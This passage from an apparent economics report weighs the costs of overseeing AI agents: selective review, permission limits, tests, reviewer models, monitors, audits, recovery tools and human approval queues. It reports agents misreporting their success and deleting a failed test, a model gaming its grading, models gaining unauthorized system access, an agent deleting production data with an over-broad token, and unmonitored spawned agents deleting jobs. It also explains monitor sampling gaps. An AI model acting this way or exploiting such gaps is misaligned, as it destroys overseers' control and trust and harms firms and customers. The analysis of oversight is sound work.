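Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested a policy of this kind on fact-checking. In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true or false. Beside each statement they saw an estimate from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, of the probability that it was true. The economists had calibrated these estimates against known answers, so that, for example, about 70% of the statements rated 70% likely to be true were true. Participants could search the web and earned 35 cents for each correct answer.

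People who saw the model's probabilities were right 73.5% of the time, and the model alone would have been right 73.3% of the time, but people and the model did well on different statements. When the model gave a statement a 50% chance of being true, people were right 62% of the time. When the model was confident, people would have done better to agree with it; they were right about 79% of the time on statements rated 81% likely to be true, for example. The best policy was therefore to accept the model's answer when its probability was below 33% or above 69%, and to have people judge the rest.

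In the second stage, new participants judged 40 statements each under five policies. The results for four of the policies are below, along with the accuracy of the model alone.

| Who decides | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People, without the model's probability | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People, with the probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| The model | 73.3% | None |
| The model when confident, otherwise people with the probability | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
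| The model when confident, otherwise people without the probability | 74.7% | 16 seconds |

Having people decide every case took more than twice as much of their time as selective review and gave worse results. Agarwal and colleagues traced the problem mainly to people's overconfidence in their own information, rather than to distrust of the model. In the first stage, 16% of the statements people called definitely true were false. On the confident cases, people overruled right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones, so the check would have been a bad idea even if it had taken no time.

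Selective review also beat the model alone, but whether the improvement was worth paying for depends on L. It added 1.6 correct answers per hundred statements and took 20 seconds of human time per statement, or about 21 minutes for each extra correct answer. At the online shop's rate of $30 an hour, each extra correct answer costs about $10, which is worth paying if a wrong answer costs $500 but not if it costs $5.

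The experiment counted all errors as equally bad, so the same boundaries of 33% and 69% applied to every statement. A firm would need boundaries that depend on the cost of a mistake. If an agent is 99% sure of an action, and its confidence is well calibrated, p for that action is 1%. With a 70% detection rate and a $3.70 check, a person should skip the check when a mistake costs $500 (an expected benefit of $3.50) and do it when a mistake costs $5,000 (an expected benefit of $35). Calibration is the difficult part, because most firms would have to build the kind of database of right answers that the economists already had. Even a well-calibrated model is sometimes confident and wrong, and under selective review no one sees those errors before they take effect.

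### Small differences in skill, large differences in checking

In many workplaces, employees, rather than the firm, decide how closely to check an AI's output. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand or give it to an AI, and then either accept the AI's result or check it. The worker weighs the chance of success against the effort, and redoes the task whenever a check finds an error.

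They prove that the worker's best choice is always one of these three and never a mixture, for much the same reason that Deming's rule is to check everything or nothing. For any given level of checking, each further task the worker hands over brings the same gain or loss, so it is best to hand over all of them or none. A tiny difference in ability can then lead a worker to switch from one way of working to another.

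In an example from Huang and colleagues, the AI gets a task right 65% of the time and the worker 75% of the time. A success is worth 8 to the worker and a failure −6. Suppose the effort of doing the task by hand is worth −1, and workers' ability to check is rated from 0 to 1. A worker just below 0.35 does everything by hand and checks nothing. A worker just above 0.35 gives everything to the AI and checks at about three-quarters of the maximum effort, which catches about 35% of the AI's errors. The success rate falls from 75% to 74%, but for the worker the saved effort makes up for it. The change from unchecked to checked delegation is more gradual, with checking effort rising slowly from zero.

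A better AI can make the results worse. If the AI's success rate rises to 70%, a similar worker who is very poor at checking stops doing the task by hand and accepts whatever the AI produces, so the task's success rate falls from 75% to 70%. This is rational for the worker, who saves the effort and bears less of the loss from failure than the employer does. A firm that upgrades its model and leaves the checking to its staff could therefore lose a lot of oversight at once without anyone deciding to cut it.

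The evidence for the model is thin. Huang and colleagues fitted it to one clinician reading 38 chest X-ray cases, as an illustration. The clinician got 17 cases completely right alone, the AI got 14, and the clinician using the AI got 15. Their calculation implies that the clinician spent about 107 seconds per case on checking and caught only 9% of the AI's errors. With so few cases, one or two different answers would change the 9% figure a lot. The model also holds checking ability fixed, whereas real reviewers gain and lose skill.

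### From one action to the whole firm

A firm's total spending on a check is the number of actions n times the share it checks times the price c. Better agents lower p, which lets the firm check a smaller share. They also give the firm reason to use agents for more work, which raises n, and for more important work, which raises L.

Suppose a firm starts with 1,000 actions a month and the 2% error rate from the first example, and spends $3,000 checking them all at $3 each. A better model then lowers the error rate to 0.5%, and the firm expands to 10,000 actions. If errors were equally likely in every action, none would be worth checking any more. But suppose a fifth of the actions, which the firm can identify in advance, still go wrong 2% of the time, and the rest go wrong only 0.125% of the time. Checking an action in the risky fifth is worth $7.00 and checking one of the others is worth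 $0.44, so the firm checks only the 2,000 risky actions and spends $6,000. Its total spending on checks has doubled, even though the checking cost per action has fallen from $3.00 to $0.60.

The rows below show how the total changes under other assumptions, counting only the price of the checks.

| | Actions | Share checked | Price of a check | Total | Per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000 | All | $3.00 | $3,000 | $3.00 |
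| Better agent, ten times the work | 10,000 | One in 5 | $3.00 | $6,000 | $0.60 |
| Better agent, four times the work | 4,000 | One in 5 | $3.00 | $2,400 | $0.60 |
| Risky actions become rarer | 10,000 | One in 20 | $3.00 | $1,500 | $0.15 |
| Each error costs $5,000 | 10,000 | All | $3.00 | $30,000 | $3.00 |
| A much cheaper check | 10,000 | All | $0.30 | $3,000 | $0.30 |

Total spending falls when the cost per action falls by a larger factor than the number of actions grows. In the main example the cost per action fell to a fifth, so the total would have fallen if the firm had expanded less than fivefold. With ten times the work and a $3 check, the firm would have to check fewer than one action in ten for the total to fall. To get there, the risky actions would have to become more reliable, because the firm has already stopped checking the easy ones.

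Higher stakes can cancel the saving. If each error costs $5,000, checking even the safest actions is worth $4.38 each, more than the $3.70 a check costs once delay and wrongful rejections are included. The firm then goes back to checking everything, and its cost per action returns to $3.00. Longer tasks also give an agent more chances to make a mistake. If an agent errs on one step in a thousand and never corrects itself, it makes at least one mistake in about 2% of 20-step tasks and about 10% of 100-step tasks. If tasks get longer, p for a whole task can rise even as the agent becomes more reliable at each step.

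Cheaper checks don't always reduce a firm's total spending on checks, because they become worth running on more actions. If the same check cost $0.30 and caused no delays or wrongful rejections, it would be worth running on all 10,000 actions, including those where it prevents only $0.44 of losses. The firm would be spending $3,000 again, as it did at the start, despite the 90% drop in price, but it would get much more protection for the money.

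The total falls most when a class of work becomes so reliable, and its errors cost so little, that the firm can stop checking for individual mistakes and check only a random sample to make sure that the error rate, p, hasn't changed. A sample of a given size measures the error rate about as well for 100,000 actions as for 10,000, so spending on checks for that class of work no longer has to grow with n.

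## Automated checks and recovery tools

Automated checks differ widely in cost and in how many errors they catch. A limit on refund size takes almost no computing to apply, while a monitor that follows an agent's every step can add a fifth to the computing bill. Recovery tools lower the loss L from each error rather than catching errors, and sometimes they lower it enough that a check is no longer worth having.

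An agent's action can meet five kinds of automated check, in roughly this order:

| Check | What it examines | What it produces | Cost to build | Cost to run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission limits | The tool, account and amount involved | Permission or refusal | Engineers' time for each new tool | Almost nothing |
| Tests | Work with a known right answer | Pass or fail | Working out the right answers | A little computing |
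| Second model as reviewer | The proposed action and its context | Approval or rejection | Little at first, more to measure its accuracy | Computing for every review |
| Live monitoring | The agent's actions as they happen, and often its written reasoning | Alerts and blocked actions | Detectors, and links to every system the agent uses | Computing whenever the agent runs, and staff to answer alerts |
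| Later audit | Stored records | Error estimates and past incidents | Logging and search tools | Storage, computing and reviewers |

### Permission limits and tests

The online shop's refund agent can't pay out more than $1,000 at once. That limit stops every $5,000 refund but doesn't catch a $640 refund that should have been $320. Its detection rate d is close to 100% for erroneous refunds above the limit and zero for those within it.

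Permission limits cost little per action, but they need upkeep as the agent's job grows. One such limit is a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps an agent's tools away from anything dangerous. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes sandboxing the company's coding agent as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability.

A limit also fails if someone sets it up wrongly. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. Internet access had been left open by mistake in an outside company's test environment. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that it had relied largely on that single layer of defence when it needed several.

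The same document gives a rare indication of how much labour such defences take to build. In the spring, before it discovered the incidents, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Each team could return to its old work once it met strict criteria, and most had done so by early summer. If each engineer spent two months on this, it took 25 staff-years. This follows the pattern of firm A in the J-curve example. But the work missed the environments in which outside companies tested the models, so some defences still had to be built.

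Tests examine the work itself and cost little to rerun, but they catch only the mistakes that someone thought to test for. Some firms have found that agents passed their tests and then failed customers. Tests can also be wrong. In April 2026, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments (tasks with automatic grading) for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems including broken tasks and faulty configuration.

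A firm should take test results from the testing software rather than from the agent's summary. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions for the research organization Transluce and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2% of them. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert to a new format, then reported that it had converted the tests.

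### From tests to proofs

A test tries some inputs, while a formal proof can cover every input up to a stated limit. Proofs have been rare in ordinary software because experts had to write them by hand. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a joint project with the company Theorem in which the model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years, and in some cases had to fix bugs before it could complete a proof. The project started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program many generated inputs to see whether it crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved that 239 of these tests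 would exit normally, without a crash or memory error, on any input under 64 megabytes.

These proofs are useful even to people who don't trust Claude. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that it doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense, because a proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. The checker is a small program that people have verified. A second model's opinion, by contrast, may be wrong for the same reason as the first model's.

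The human effort per proof may also fall as the number of proofs grows. In Theorem Labs' *lf-lean*, a project that translated material between two languages for machine-checked proofs, people defined once how to generate an exact specification for each item, so further translations needed no human oversight. Theorem reports a 350-fold speedup over manual verification. If that factor applied to seL4, which is a very different task, 20 person-years would become about three person-weeks.

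This method suits translation because every item must mean the same as the original. Most office work has no single standard like this. Claude's proofs also assume a simplified model of the processor and operating system, and they cover crashes and memory errors rather than everything a program could get wrong. A refund program proven not to crash could still pay $640 for a $320 grinder. Someone would have to specify the correct refund and revise the specification whenever the policy changed. Cheap proofs therefore reduce the cost of checking known requirements much more than the cost of working out what they should be.

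### Reviewer models and live monitors

Where no exact rule describes the right answer, a firm can ask a second model to judge the proposed action. This takes little time to set up, but measuring how well it works requires cases with known answers. Unless' *Approval is not oversight* (2026) reports, from Anthropic's own figures, that the automated check in the company's coding agent caught 89% of dangerous commands in a trial with 1,053 paid testers. A shop can't assume that the same model would catch 89% of mistaken refunds, which look much more like ordinary work.

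A live monitor follows the whole task, so it can detect a harmful sequence of steps that look harmless individually. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system with several stages, in which simple detectors check the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word). They send anything suspicious to more expensive automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence.

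Checking in two stages saves a great deal of money. If a detector costs a tenth of a cent per action and passes 1% of actions to an investigator that costs 50 cents, the average cost is 0.6 cents per action, compared with 50 cents for investigating every action. But both stages have to recognize an error to catch it, so if each catches 90% of the errors it sees, together they catch 81%.

OpenAI estimates that its monitoring costs roughly 20% as much as the computing it monitors, although this varies a lot between workloads. At that rate, an agent task that uses $1 of computing costs another $0.20 to monitor. If a monitor catches 80% of errors and each error costs $500, the monitor's computing pays for itself when more than one task in 2,000 goes wrong. Monitoring is a running cost, because the bill grows with every task.

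New models make different mistakes from their predecessors, and they may also be harder to monitor. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, tracked the properties that make it possible to catch an agent doing something undesirable. Their tests of new models for the UK AI Security Institute indicate that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected.

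Sometimes a check stops running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the record of what they would have flagged, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security analyst's reading of the company document of the same name. Anthropic later reviewed the stored conversations and found no evidence of worrying misuse. A firm can guard against such a lapse by regularly sending a harmless test case that the filter should block, which costs almost nothing.

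### Later audits and Anthropic's own figures

A later audit can reveal a pattern of errors, help estimate the error rate and show the firm that it has something to repair, although it can't prevent the action it examines. These benefits depend on someone looking at the records. *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, an analysis by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, describes logs that no one queries as "archaeology." At least some of the organizations whose systems Anthropic's models had entered learned of it only when someone notified them, months after the earliest activity.

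Anthropic audited some kinds of traffic much more heavily than others. The security analyst lists the rates in the August report, which covers the period to mid-July 2026. One monitor checked 25% of the consequential tool calls from common coding agents but only 0.2% of other internal traffic that involved tools. The security incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk from its models all occurred in traffic sampled at 0.2%.

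If a monitor checks only 0.2% of wrong actions and flags 90% of those, it detects 0.18% of all wrong actions. Detection is more likely if a harmful episode leaves many records. If an episode leaves 100 records and they are sampled at random, the monitor has an 18% chance of checking at least one at a 0.2% sampling rate, and is almost certain to check one at a 25% rate. Light sampling can measure common errors cheaply, but it is likely to miss rare, serious ones.

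Some activity left no monitoring records to sample. The analyst describes an employee whose agent started other agents on a computing cluster, outside any monitoring. One of them deleted a large number of jobs, and staff discovered it only because of the damage. Anthropic thinks the agent intended to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies publish figures on how they oversee their own agents, and includes some of Anthropic's. Park's (2026) Korean summary, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, gives Anthropic's figures for August 2026. About 30,000 agents were active at once on the company's busiest internal platform. Monitors covered all agents' actions and blocked 0.002% of them, and people reviewed about 50 cases a week.

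The 100% figure and the sampling rates probably measure different things, which would explain why they seem inconsistent. The sampling rates are for monitors that read records afterwards, while the 100% figure, from August, counts actions that passed through any kind of monitor. Anthropic also reported at the end of August that it had extended its later audits to most other internal uses of agents.

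The share of actions that monitors block is a poor measure of safety unless the detection rate is also known. Ignoring false alarms, the block rate equals the share of actions that are dangerous multiplied by the share of dangerous actions the monitors catch. If the monitors catch 89% of dangerous actions, a 0.002% block rate implies that about one action in 400,000 is dangerous and gets through. If they catch only 10%, it implies about one in 5,600. Park notes that outsiders could not verify the system without the detection rate on known failures and independent attempts to defeat the monitors.

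The closest thing to an outside check is *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed the internal version of Anthropic's August report for the evaluation group METR. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly light, and Anthropic had the right to veto it, though it removed nothing.

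The cost figures support the view that oversight is moving from people to software. If each of the 50 weekly reviews took an hour, they would occupy little more than one full-time employee. Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical employees would need half the working week to read everything their own agents produced. But the software's share of the work is growing. Neely (2026), in *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)*, cites Anthropic's finding that the share of its agent sessions spent managing other agents, writing instructions, building monitors and checking output rose from 10% to 22% in six months. As Neely says, one unusual company is weak evidence for a general rule. Not all of that work is oversight, either. Still, the share rose at a firm that uses agents more heavily than almost any other.

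### How much several checks catch together

Suppose 5% of an agent's actions are wrong and three checks each catch 80% of errors. If the checks fail independently, each one lets through a fifth of the errors that reach it. The share of actions that are uncaught errors is

5% × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04%

or one action in 2,500. Now suppose that 10% of errors are invisible to every check, perhaps because the agent and all the checks rely on the same outdated price list. The checks still catch 80% of the other errors. The share that gets through is

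5% × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.54%

which is about thirteen times as high. A firm might not notice the difference when it tests its checks. If it plants errors to see how many each check catches, it can plant only the kinds it has thought of, and those are unlikely to be the invisible ones. It would measure 80%, multiply, and conclude that it had reached 0.04%.

The value of each additional check below assumes that an uncaught error costs $500.

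| Number of checks | Uncaught, if independent | Uncaught, if 10% are invisible | Value of the latest check per action, if 10% are invisible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | – |
| 1 | 1% | 1.4% | $18.00 |
| 2 | 0.2% | 0.68% | $3.60 |
| 3 | 0.04% | 0.54% | $0.72 |
| 4 | 0.008% | 0.51% | $0.14 |

However many checks of this kind the firm adds, at least 0.5% of actions will be uncaught errors, which cost it an average of $2.50 per action. A fourth check like the others would save 14 cents per action. A check that caught half of the invisible errors and nothing else would save $1.25, almost nine times as much, though it would do very badly in a test on ordinary errors. Comparing the agent's prices with a supplier's invoices might be such a check.

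Each check also rejects some good work. At the rate and cost assumed in the previous section, the third check's wrongful rejections cost about 19 cents per action, about a quarter of its 72-cent benefit, before computing costs.

Engineers learned long ago not to assume that separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, had 27 people separately write programs from the same specification, then ran each program on a million test cases. Several programs failed on the same case far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent, because some parts of the problem were hard for everyone.

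AI models share mistakes too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of benchmark questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies built them.

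*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, and that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. Both studies are from early or mid 2025, so they tested models well behind today's, but the trend they found is bad for a firm that plans to have one strong model check another.

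Neither study measured how often a reviewer model misses an agent's error in real work, so the 10% in the example is only an illustration. A reviewer that would have made the same mistake seems likely to approve it, so the true share could easily be higher. If 30% of errors were invisible to all three checks, 1.5% of actions would be uncaught errors, nearly forty times the figure for independent checks. Buying the reviewer from a different company probably helps somewhat. Checks that don't rely on a model's judgement, such as permission limits, exact rules and proofs, should help more.

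### Making mistakes cheaper

Some errors will get through any set of checks, and what they cost depends on how quickly the firm can notice and repair them. A simple model of the loss is

L = harm per hour × (hours to detect + hours to restore) + harm that no one can undo

Suppose an agent enters wrong prices on the shop's website. The shop loses $40 an hour, takes eight hours to notice and two more to restore the old prices, and suffers $100 of lasting harm from annoyed customers. The loss L is 10 × $40 + $100 = $500. Each recovery method reduces a different part of it.

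Backups shorten recovery time but require storage and regular practice in restoring from them. They recover only what existed when the copy was made, so a firm with nightly backups can lose up to a day's work. In February 2026, Anthropic went back to a saved copy of a model in training after noticing that the model had started to game its grading, and lost three days of training. If the company had noticed a week later, it would have lost ten days, so the value of a backup depends on how good the monitoring is.

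Staging means trying a change on a separate copy of the system before applying it to the real one. A mistake that shows up there does almost no harm. But the firm has to maintain the copy, and every change takes longer to reach customers. Staging also misses problems that appear only with real customers or real data.

A firm can limit how much one action can change. If the pricing agent gets 20,000 prices wrong at once and each wrong price costs $5, the firm loses $100,000. If the agent has to wait for a check on sales after the first 100 prices, and the check catches the error, the firm loses $500. The limit doesn't make the agent more accurate, and it also slows down correct changes.

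When an action can't be undone directly, a second action can sometimes cancel its effect. This is called a compensating transaction, and an example is charging a customer to recover an accidental refund. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, proposed dividing a long database job into steps and giving each step its own compensating transaction, so that a failure partway through would not leave the job half done. Compensation doesn't restore the original state exactly. The customer may already have spent the refund, and both entries will still appear on the bank statement.

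Few agent actions appear to be irreversible. But when Anthropic analysed agents across its customers' products, it had to examine each action in isolation and could not see how actions combined into longer sequences. A hundred emails to the wrong customers could do lasting damage even if each one were reversible.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On April 24, 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, gave a coding agent a routine task in the company's staging environment. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026), an article for IBM that draws on an interview with Crane, describes the nine-second incident that followed. The agent ran into a problem with its login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token with far wider powers than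 the task required and deleted the volume, which held the company's real data.

Several protections that should have been separate failed together. The agent had explicit safety rules, but they were only instructions to the model, and nothing enforced them. The staging and production volumes had the same name, and the token worked on both. The hosting company, Railway, required no confirmation before deleting the volume. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* explains that the same command also deleted the backups stored with it. A backup that the same action can delete has the same weakness as a reviewer model that misses the same errors as the agent.

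Crane learned of the problem almost at once, when people began texting that systems were down. Nearly all the loss came from the time it took to restore the data. PocketOS was still restoring it 30 hours later, and its customers were without reservation records and new signups. Railway had recovered the data by April 27, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back*.

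Railway already had a feature that kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, but it did not apply to deletions made through the interface the agent used. Railway extended it to those deletions within days. The extension required some engineering time and two days of extra storage for each deleted volume. The extension would have helped equally if a person had made the mistake.

### What a halt switch can and can't stop

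OpenAI has recently invested in a recovery tool for stopping ongoing harm. In September 2026, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for eleven days after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the safeguards it had in place by November, including a central system that can stop any job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

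Those 35 seconds start only when someone gives the order. In the procedure OpenAI described in August, the company aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring flagged a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff then had up to 30 minutes to establish that the alarm was false, and were expected to pause the activity if they couldn't. If those targets still apply, an hour could pass before the halt order. At $1,000 of harm per hour, that hour would cost $1,000 and the 35 seconds about $10, so faster alerts and decisions would now save far more than a faster switch.

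A halt would not have prevented the deletion at PocketOS, which took only nine seconds. Halting an agent helps when it sends one wrong invoice a minute or keeps probing a network, but it does almost nothing against a single destructive command. A firm needs a permission limit set beforehand, or a delay before the command takes effect, to guard against that.

### When recovery makes a check unnecessary

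Recovery and checking are partly substitutes, because a check is worth p × d × L and recovery lowers L. In the previous section's example, the error rate (p) is 2%, the detection rate (d) is 70% and the loss per error (L) is $500, so the check prevents $7.00 of losses per action and costs $3.70.

Suppose this is the agent that enters prices, and better backups and alerts cut the time to detect and restore from ten hours to two and a half. The loss falls from $500 to $200, of which $100 is the part that no one can undo. If the recovery tools cost 50 cents per action, the firm's costs are:

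| | Checks and recovery tools | Remaining losses | Total per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| Check only | $3.70 | $3.00 | $6.70 |
| Recovery only | $0.50 | $4.00 | $4.50 |
| Both | $4.20 | $1.20 | $5.40 |

The firm should keep the check if it has no recovery tools, but with them the check prevents only $2.80 of losses, which is less than it costs. Recovery's advantage also grows with volume, because a backup system costs about the same for 10,000 actions as for 1,000, while most of the check's cost recurs with each action. In this respect, recovery tools are closer to a one-time investment than reviewer models or monitors are.

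The saving disappears if the firm also relied on the check to find out about errors. If dropping it raises the time to detect and restore back to ten hours, L returns to $500 and the firm pays $10.50 per action, more than if it had bought nothing. A firm that relies on recovery can do some of its checking after the action instead of before, but it still has to look for errors.

Suppose an outage costs PocketOS $1,000 an hour and one deletion command in a thousand is a mistake. A three-day outage costs $72,000, so a confirmation step that catches 80% of mistakes prevents an average of $57.60 of losses per deletion, far more than the online shop's price of $1.50 per approval. If the 48-hour delay lets the company restore everything in an hour, the same step prevents only 80 cents of losses per deletion, and the company should drop it. It should still require confirmation before the agent permanently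 erases a volume that is already waiting for deletion, since no later step could bring the data back.

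## Human sign-off and the limits of attention

Human sign-off is the hardest part of oversight to scale because confirming a permanent deletion takes a person a few minutes, and people tend to pay less careful attention as approvals pile up. But approvers do more than catch errors, so a firm that counts only the errors they catch will undervalue them.

### What an approver adds

An approver may know what the firm wanted even if nobody wrote it down. Passi and Singh studied a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on routine analyses, such as comparing how fast fruit flies walk with a light on and with it off. The laboratory calculates each fly's average speed and then averages across the flies. One agent used a single fly to represent the group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the allowed margin and the agent passed. The researchers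 found the shortcut only when they went through the agent's steps, and judged the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

The laboratory could now write a test for this shortcut and have software run it. This part of an approver's value shrinks as people write down what they know, and grows again whenever the agent gets a new kind of task.

An approver can also have authority to commit the firm. If a customer's grinder breaks a week after the guarantee expires, the online shop's policy doesn't allow a refund, but the shop may prefer to pay $320 to keep the customer. A check can't establish the right answer, because there isn't one until someone entitled to spend the shop's money decides.

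Finally, an approver answers for the result, which gives at least one person a reason to care whether it is right. This works only if the approver could have prevented the failure. Passi and Singh warn that users can become "moral crumple zones", people who absorb the blame for failures that others shaped. The employee who approved the $640 refund was close to this position, because checking the amount against the order would have shown nothing wrong.

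### Why the queue grows faster than the work

At three minutes per approval, one reviewer can handle 20 requests an hour. The simplest formula in queueing theory gives the average time from a request's arrival to its clearance:

time to clearance = 1 hour / (requests the reviewer can handle per hour − requests arriving per hour)

At 15 requests an hour this is a fifth of an hour, or 12 minutes. At 19 it is a full hour.

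| Requests per hour | Share of the reviewer's time in use | Average time to clearance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 6 minutes |
| 15 | 75% | 12 minutes |
| 18 | 90% | 30 minutes |
| 19 | 95% | 60 minutes |
| 19.5 | 97.5% | 2 hours |

The review takes an average of three minutes in every row, and the rest is waiting. A reviewer can't use idle minutes to review requests that haven't arrived yet, so a burst of requests leaves a backlog. At 19 requests an hour, the reviewer has only enough spare time to clear one extra request per hour. At 20 or more, the queue keeps growing.

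The formula assumes that requests arrive at random and that review times vary a lot. If every review took exactly three minutes, the average time at 19 requests an hour would be about 32 minutes instead of 60, but it would still rise without limit as arrivals approached 20 an hour.

These waits can change whether a check is worth having. The check that prevents $7.00 of losses per action costs $3.70, including 50 cents for delay. If 50 cents is the cost of a 12-minute delay, an hour's delay costs $2.50 and brings the total to $5.70. A two-hour delay brings it to $8.20, which is more than the check saves, even though the reviewer's accuracy and wage haven't changed.

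A busy reviewer can shorten the queue by hurrying. At 19 requests an hour, cutting each review from three minutes to two reduces the average time to clearance from 60 minutes to about five and a half, and saves the firm about $3.27 per action in wages and delay. If hurrying also halves the detection rate d, from 70% to 35%, the extra losses are $3.50 per action, which leaves the firm slightly worse off. Those losses may not appear for months, though, while the saving is obvious to everyone.

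The other solution is to hire more reviewers. If the shop's requests grow tenfold, it has 10,000 refunds a month to approve. Three reviewers working 160 hours each can handle 9,600, so the backlog grows by 400 a month until the shop hires a fourth. Larger teams cope better with bursts. Two reviewers who share a queue of 38 requests an hour clear each request about 31 minutes after it arrives, on average, which is about half the time one reviewer takes with 19 an hour. But the wage bill grows in line with the number of approvals.

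### Approving less and interrupting more

Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent accept 93% of permission prompts, and it describes "approval fatigue," in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The high acceptance rate alone doesn't show inattention, because if 98% of an agent's proposed actions are fine, a perfectly attentive reviewer will accept 98% of them. To tell whether its reviewers are paying attention, a firm needs to know how many bad requests they accept.

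*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for what happens when agents act faster than people can review. Repeated requests tire reviewers and make them less careful, until their review becomes reflexive. This can go on for a long time before a failure exposes it.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides evidence on how people supervise agents as they gain experience. It uses two kinds of data from late 2025 and early 2026. Interactive sessions with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, let the researchers follow a task from beginning to end. A random sample of 998,481 tool calls from customers' own products covered many more uses but showed only one action at a time. For privacy reasons, the researchers had Claude classify the data rather than reading it themselves.

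People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent as they gain experience. New users approve each step and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. Users' reasons for interrupting partly support this interpretation. The most common, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, which is knowledge a good approver adds. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and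 December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

But experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, and some newcomers may approve each step only because the product asks for approval by default and they haven't changed the settings. In customers' products, people were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, where mistakes are probably harder to spot. Interruptions and halt switches also come too late to stop a mistake that takes only seconds.

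The figures look more like a change in how users supervise agents than like neglect, but they don't show that the new method catches as many errors. A user who stops the agent at every serious mistake and one who misses half of them could both interrupt 9% of turns. Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to supervise this way because people can test and review it before release. Where checking an answer takes as much expertise as producing it, watching and interrupting may be a poor replacement for approval.

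### Saving approval for what can't be undone

Only 0.8% of the tool calls in the sample appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If a firm required sign-off only for these, a person would approve one action in 125, and a reviewer who handles 20 requests an hour could cover 2,500 actions an hour. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls. Anthropic treats that figure as an upper bound because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

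A small share of actions can still affect a large share of tasks. If the 0.8% of actions that are irreversible were scattered at random, a task with 100 tool calls would have a 55% chance of including at least one. This may help reconcile the 0.8% with later research, which found that people delegated consequential tasks in more than half of about 250,000 conversations with Claude, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic’s Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026). Three outside groups designed those studies and analysed the results, while Anthropic collected the data, as its *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) explains. A consequential task isn't necessarily irreversible, but a firm shouldn't take the 0.8% to mean that little is at stake.

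Based on its February findings, Anthropic argues that regulators should not require a person to approve every action, because this would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company sells the agent and benefits when customers let it run, but the queueing arithmetic supports the same conclusion, since a reviewer who must also approve the other 124 actions has less time for the one that matters.

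### Six agent hours for every employee hour

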